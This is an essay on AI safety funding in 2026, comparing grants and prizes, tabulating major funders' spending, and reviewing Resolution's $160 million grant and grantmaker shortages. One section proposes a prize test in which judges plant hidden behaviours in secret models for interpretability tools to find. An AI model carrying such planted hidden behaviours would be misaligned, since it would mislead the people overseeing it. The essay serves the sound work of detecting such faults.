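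Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, chose ordinary grants. Its 2026 call offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to *Event Recap* (2026), from Ohio State's TDAI. A grant that size can pay for staff and rented computers, which the trojan prizes could never have done. With grants, the funder has to choose before anyone knows whether a method works, and Schmidt Sciences has been slow to choose. Applications closed in May and decisions were due in the summer, but Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that no awards had been announced by 1 November. Schmidt Sciences is also running a contest between red and blue teams of interpretability researchers, which may provide the tests that such grants need.

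The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on making AIs accept correction, which is much harder to check than interpretability. It keeps its grants and prizes separate, much as Yudkowsky suggested in 2022. Its first round gave $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. With prizes, the fund doesn't have to guess who will succeed, but it still has to decide which finished theory is good. The prizes will attract new work only if researchers expect more prizes to follow.

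Prizes can also work well outside research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes investor Jaan Tallinn's money, offers $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to start inspecting one another under independent supervision. An inspection is easier to verify than a theory of corrigibility, though someone will still have to judge whether the supervisor was independent enough.

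### A condition for an interpretability prize

The known false passes suggest what a larger prize should demand. Here is one possible condition, for a tool that finds hidden faults in models:

*The judges secretly prepare 40 models. Twenty have one planted behaviour each, and 20 went through similar training without one. Each team submits a program, which the judges run once. For each model, it names one behaviour and a small set of components that cause it, or reports that it found nothing. A program wins if it meets all of these requirements:*

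1. *It names the right behaviour in at least 12 of the 20 altered models, and names any behaviour in at most 2 of the 20 clean ones.*
2. *In at least 12 of the models it got right, ablating the named components in full removes at least half of the behaviour. This holds for two kinds of ablation and on prompts that the judges have reworded. Random sets of the same size remove less than a tenth, and the model's other abilities drop by no more than 5%.*
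3. *It finds at least four more behaviours than a paid rival team with the same computing budget, using only questions and simple probes.*
4. *It does all of this again on a second secret set of 40 models.*

The clean models screen out methods that produce an explanation for any network. A program that raises false alarms 30% of the time would stay within the false-alarm limit only about 4% of the time. Ablating whole components rules out dormant pathways, because removing something the model doesn't use changes nothing. A program that finds the main parts of a mechanism but misses the backups will also fail, because the behaviour will survive the ablation. The condition requires only *a* set of components that causes the behaviour, so two teams with different answers can both be right.

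Prizes attract many entrants, so the second set of models guards against a weak program winning by luck. A program that finds only 40% of planted behaviours on average has about a 6% chance of finding 12 or more out of 20. If 50 such programs enter and their results are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one meets the first target. Requiring a program to repeat the result on the second set cuts this to about 15%.

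The thresholds are guesses, so a funder should test them on practice models first. The funder could also pay $50,000 to each of the ten teams that do best on those models, so that people without a salary can afford to continue. Even a winning team would have shown only that its tool works on planted faults, and no prize condition can determine in advance how useful the tool will be.

### How fast the spending has grown

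Yudkowsky suggested prizes on the scale of a billion dollars. Funders have since reached that scale, but mostly through grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

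Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, has estimated what the other main funders spend on AI safety, including policy work:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
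| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because Manifund adds up two public lists of grants that cover more than technical work. With the smaller funders included, the total rises from about $570 million to about $1.85 billion, though some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another.

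Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts a possible next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two companies going public. Coefficient Giving says it is unclear how much will arrive or when, but it is helping its grantees grow now so they can use the money if it comes.

### Interpretability's share

None of these totals lists interpretability separately. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* comes closest for a large funder, and is based on a few hours spent sorting Open Philanthropy's public grants for 2024. It counted $28 million for technical safety, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. Interpretability shared the remaining $9 million or so with robustness, value alignment, forecasting, fieldbuilding and other work, so its share was below 32% and probably well below. Technical funding excluding evaluations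 had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million.

The count is rough because the writer classified most grants by name alone, and Open Philanthropy often adds grants to its public list late. The $168 million it now reports for 2024 also covers security and fieldbuilding, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Still, the writer was probably right about the direction. In the year after Yudkowsky's interview, the largest funder moved towards work that is easy to check, but chose tests of behaviour over studies of internals. The writer worried that such tests would show when dangerous systems had arrived but would do nothing to stop them.

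AI companies pay for much of interpretability research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Across five large companies, it estimates that the share of staff on safety teams of all kinds is less than 5% at the highest and less than 1% at the lowest. It also estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on adjusting models' outputs through training, the kind of alignment work that most directly improves a product. Investors fund interpretability too. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. That round was several times the total in the 2024 analysis for all work other than evaluations, including interpretability.

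Most government money comes through programmes that cover several fields. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in public and private support and has announced its first 60 grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to the project. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness or assurance.

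The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that American agencies go further and use prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if somebody makes one that meets a set standard. But the memo also says it may be too early for standard measures of interpretability. If so, it is also too early for advance market commitments, because the government would have no standard to write into the contract.

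Interpretability has therefore grown without the billion-dollar prizes Yudkowsky proposed, mostly with money from people who hope to use or sell the results. This fits the earlier point that checkable work rarely stays neglected. Because nobody has tried the prizes, we don't know whether they would have worked.

### The largest grant

Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise the debate proposal. The grant nearly equals the total Coefficient Giving committed to this kind of work in 2024.

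Resolution brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how networks learn. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to spend heavily on AI agents that do research. Its research topics include debate and other ways to supervise strong systems, theories of learning, game theory, and methods for estimating how often a network will do something rare. Some of this overlaps with interpretability. It aims to find reasons to believe a safety claim, namely that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it.

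One such reason could be a theorem that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't expect to prove the theorem for real neural networks, and it says all its approaches could fail.

Resolution also makes nearly the opposite argument to Yudkowsky's. It argues that theory is easier to automate because it gives researchers better ways to reject false progress, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". This is true of a proof's validity, which a program can check. But Resolution also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that even a formal proof would leave room for doubt because its theories will be simplified. Its case for using theory and experiment together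 is stronger, since a false idea would then have to pass both kinds of test.

Funders can check that one early result is correct, but not whether it will be useful. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how a Resolution researcher had AI agents translate a known theorem about singularities into Lean, the proof-checking language. The work took about a week, produced some 600,000 lines and cost an estimated $135,000. Anyone can run the checker to confirm that the proof is valid. Resolution calls the result groundwork for studying how networks generalise, which it may be, but the checker can't confirm that.

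The grant is partly staged. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and Resolution's computing needs. Neither condition concerns research findings. A funder can observe hiring, but hiring measures growth, and a struggling research programme can hire as easily as a successful one. Resolution also says it will count evidence that alignment is hard as a worthwhile result, which is honest and sensible but makes it unclear what failure would look like.

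Coefficient Giving could ask for a better test that still suits theoretical work. For instance, Resolution could use its theories to predict the outcomes of 20 training experiments before anyone runs them, while a second team predicts the same outcomes from past results alone. If Resolution's predictions were no better than the second team's after two years, Coefficient Giving would have a reason to slow its funding. The test would fit Resolution's plans, since Resolution describes this cycle of theory, prediction and experiment as the way science normally advances.

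At a conference debate with Irving in August 2026, Yudkowsky called the alignment of superintelligence "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signalled strong disagreement.

A smaller grant tests Yudkowsky's doubts about paying acknowledged geniuses from other fields to work on alignment. Coefficient Giving gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Yudkowsky may be right, and it would be worth deciding soon what would count as great work from the institute.

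### Whether grantmakers are the bottleneck

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and when nobody has time to investigate a grant, the money tends to wait another year. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was still called Open Philanthropy, had already said that a shortage of grantmakers limited the work. But he added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

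The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, finds the shortage hard to believe when good organisations still lack money. He argues that if SFF's use of temporary evaluators works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and that otherwise SFF is doing harm and should stop.

Coefficient Giving's side can reasonably reply that some organisations want money from a second source to avoid depending on one funder, and that others could use more money but not well enough to beat the alternatives. Most importantly, SFF responds to applications, whereas Coefficient Giving increasingly decides what organisation ought to exist and then looks for a founder, which takes far longer. Part-time evaluation also has problems. SFF's 2026 main round, with twelve part-time recommenders, recommended $63 million for 115 grants, and the head of the company that runs it said the process had "created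 confusion and uncertainty" and delayed decisions.

None of this shows whose grants are better. SFF and Coefficient Giving have funded many of the same organisations, so somebody could compare how projects turned out where the two funders disagreed. If the projects favoured by the part-time evaluators did as well as the others, that would settle the argument in Alexander's favour.

Grantmakers should need less time to evaluate checkable work, but only after somebody has built the check. Suppose an investigator spends 20 hours on each application, and a standard set of automatic controls would cut that to 2 hours but take 500 hours to build. The controls would start saving time overall at the 28th application. For 197 applications, the number ARC received in 2022, they would cut the total from 3,940 hours to 894, including the time to build them. Funders could share the controls, and the savings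 would grow with every round.

Automatic controls help most when a team already has results, such as when it applies for a renewal. They don't help anyone find a founder or decide whether a correct finding matters. They would make no difference to much of the work that Coefficient Giving says its staff don't have enough time for.

Meanwhile it has sped up by relaxing its procedures. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation, and Tsimerman's took 12 days. Moving quickly is reasonable for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, and a quick first grant does little harm if the renewal is strict. But errors in interpretability have been slow to come to light, so rushing the renewal would be a mistake. There may also be too few people to do the work, which adding grantmakers would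 not fix. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Resolution says that experienced founders are scarce and that hiring them may make the shortage worse.

### Yudkowsky as an evaluator

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he lacked the stamina to supervise funders. He is now one of 15 confirmed part-time evaluators, along with Soares, Ngo and Alexander, for Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that advises several donors at once. The evaluators share a fee of 2% on top of the grants. The first round should distribute about $45 million, so each evaluator would receive roughly $60,000 if they split the full fee evenly.

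Lightcone Commons expected its recommendations around 23 October 2026. On 1 November, Manifund found that Lightcone Commons still hadn't published a list of grants or a total, though applicants had apparently heard back. One applicant, Manifold Markets, which hosts Yudkowsky's bet against interpretability, said it would receive $275,000. A second round closes in mid-December.

The full list will show whether the group favours interpretability, but not what Yudkowsky wanted, since 15 people with different views influence the result. Lightcone Commons could let people check the grantmakers as well as the grantees by publishing each evaluator's scores and a sentence on what would show, two years later, that the grant had been a mistake.
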